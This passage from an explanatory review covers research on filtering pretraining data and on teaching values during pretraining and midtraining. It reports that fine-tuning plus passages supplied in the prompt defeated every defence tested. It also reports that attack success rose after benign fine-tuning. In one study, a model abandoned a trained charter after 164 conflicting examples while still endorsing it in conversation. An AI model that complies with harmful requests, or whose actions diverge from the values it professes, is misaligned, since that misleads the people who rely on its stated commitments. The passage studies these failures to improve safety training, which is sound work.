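O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Filtering pretraining data seems to work poorly for tendencies. Other researchers had pretrained models without toxic or otherwise harmful text, and these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. A model may need some understanding of harm to refuse harmful requests.

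Filtering has limits even for knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with a passage supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, although collecting suitable data could be expensive.

How long the effect of filtering lasts may also depend on model size. Restoring missing knowledge is ordinary learning, so larger models might recover it with less text, but O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size.

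### Teaching values earlier

Several projects in 2026 moved the teaching of good behaviour into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that this still reduced misalignment after the usual later stages of training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit also survives fine-tuning on an unrelated subject. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, into about 10% of pretraining documents. Some 3-billion-parameter models were trained on the comments from the start, some only near the end, and some not at all. All then received the same safety training.

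After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model followed the principles less well, but those that had seen the comments from the start still did better than the others. Early exposure gave no clear protection against attacks, however, and their success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% in every model. The researchers measured values by the probabilities that the models gave to set answers, so the advantage in following the principles may not carry over to what the models write.

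Another experiment did find that timing affects how well safety survives. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models were safest after benign fine-tuning on mathematics when safety data was introduced about 20% of the way through pretraining. With a different method of choosing the model's output, introducing it from the start worked best.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in models of up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens describing a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews to trading runs. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing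 164 of the assignments with ones that favoured saving money cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

Those 164 examples contained less than 1/2,000 as much text as the charter training. This comparison makes the training look more fragile than it was, because the other assignments fitted either motive and only the replacements showed which one to follow. The effect also worked in reverse, as a model trained to save money did so 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after the same number of examples favouring the charter.

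Small amounts of conflicting data also weakened the charter's influence in models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters did not learn the charter at any dose tried, up to 50 million tokens. In these experiments, some minimum size seems to help a model learn such values, but the larger models showed no sign of retaining them despite conflicting data.
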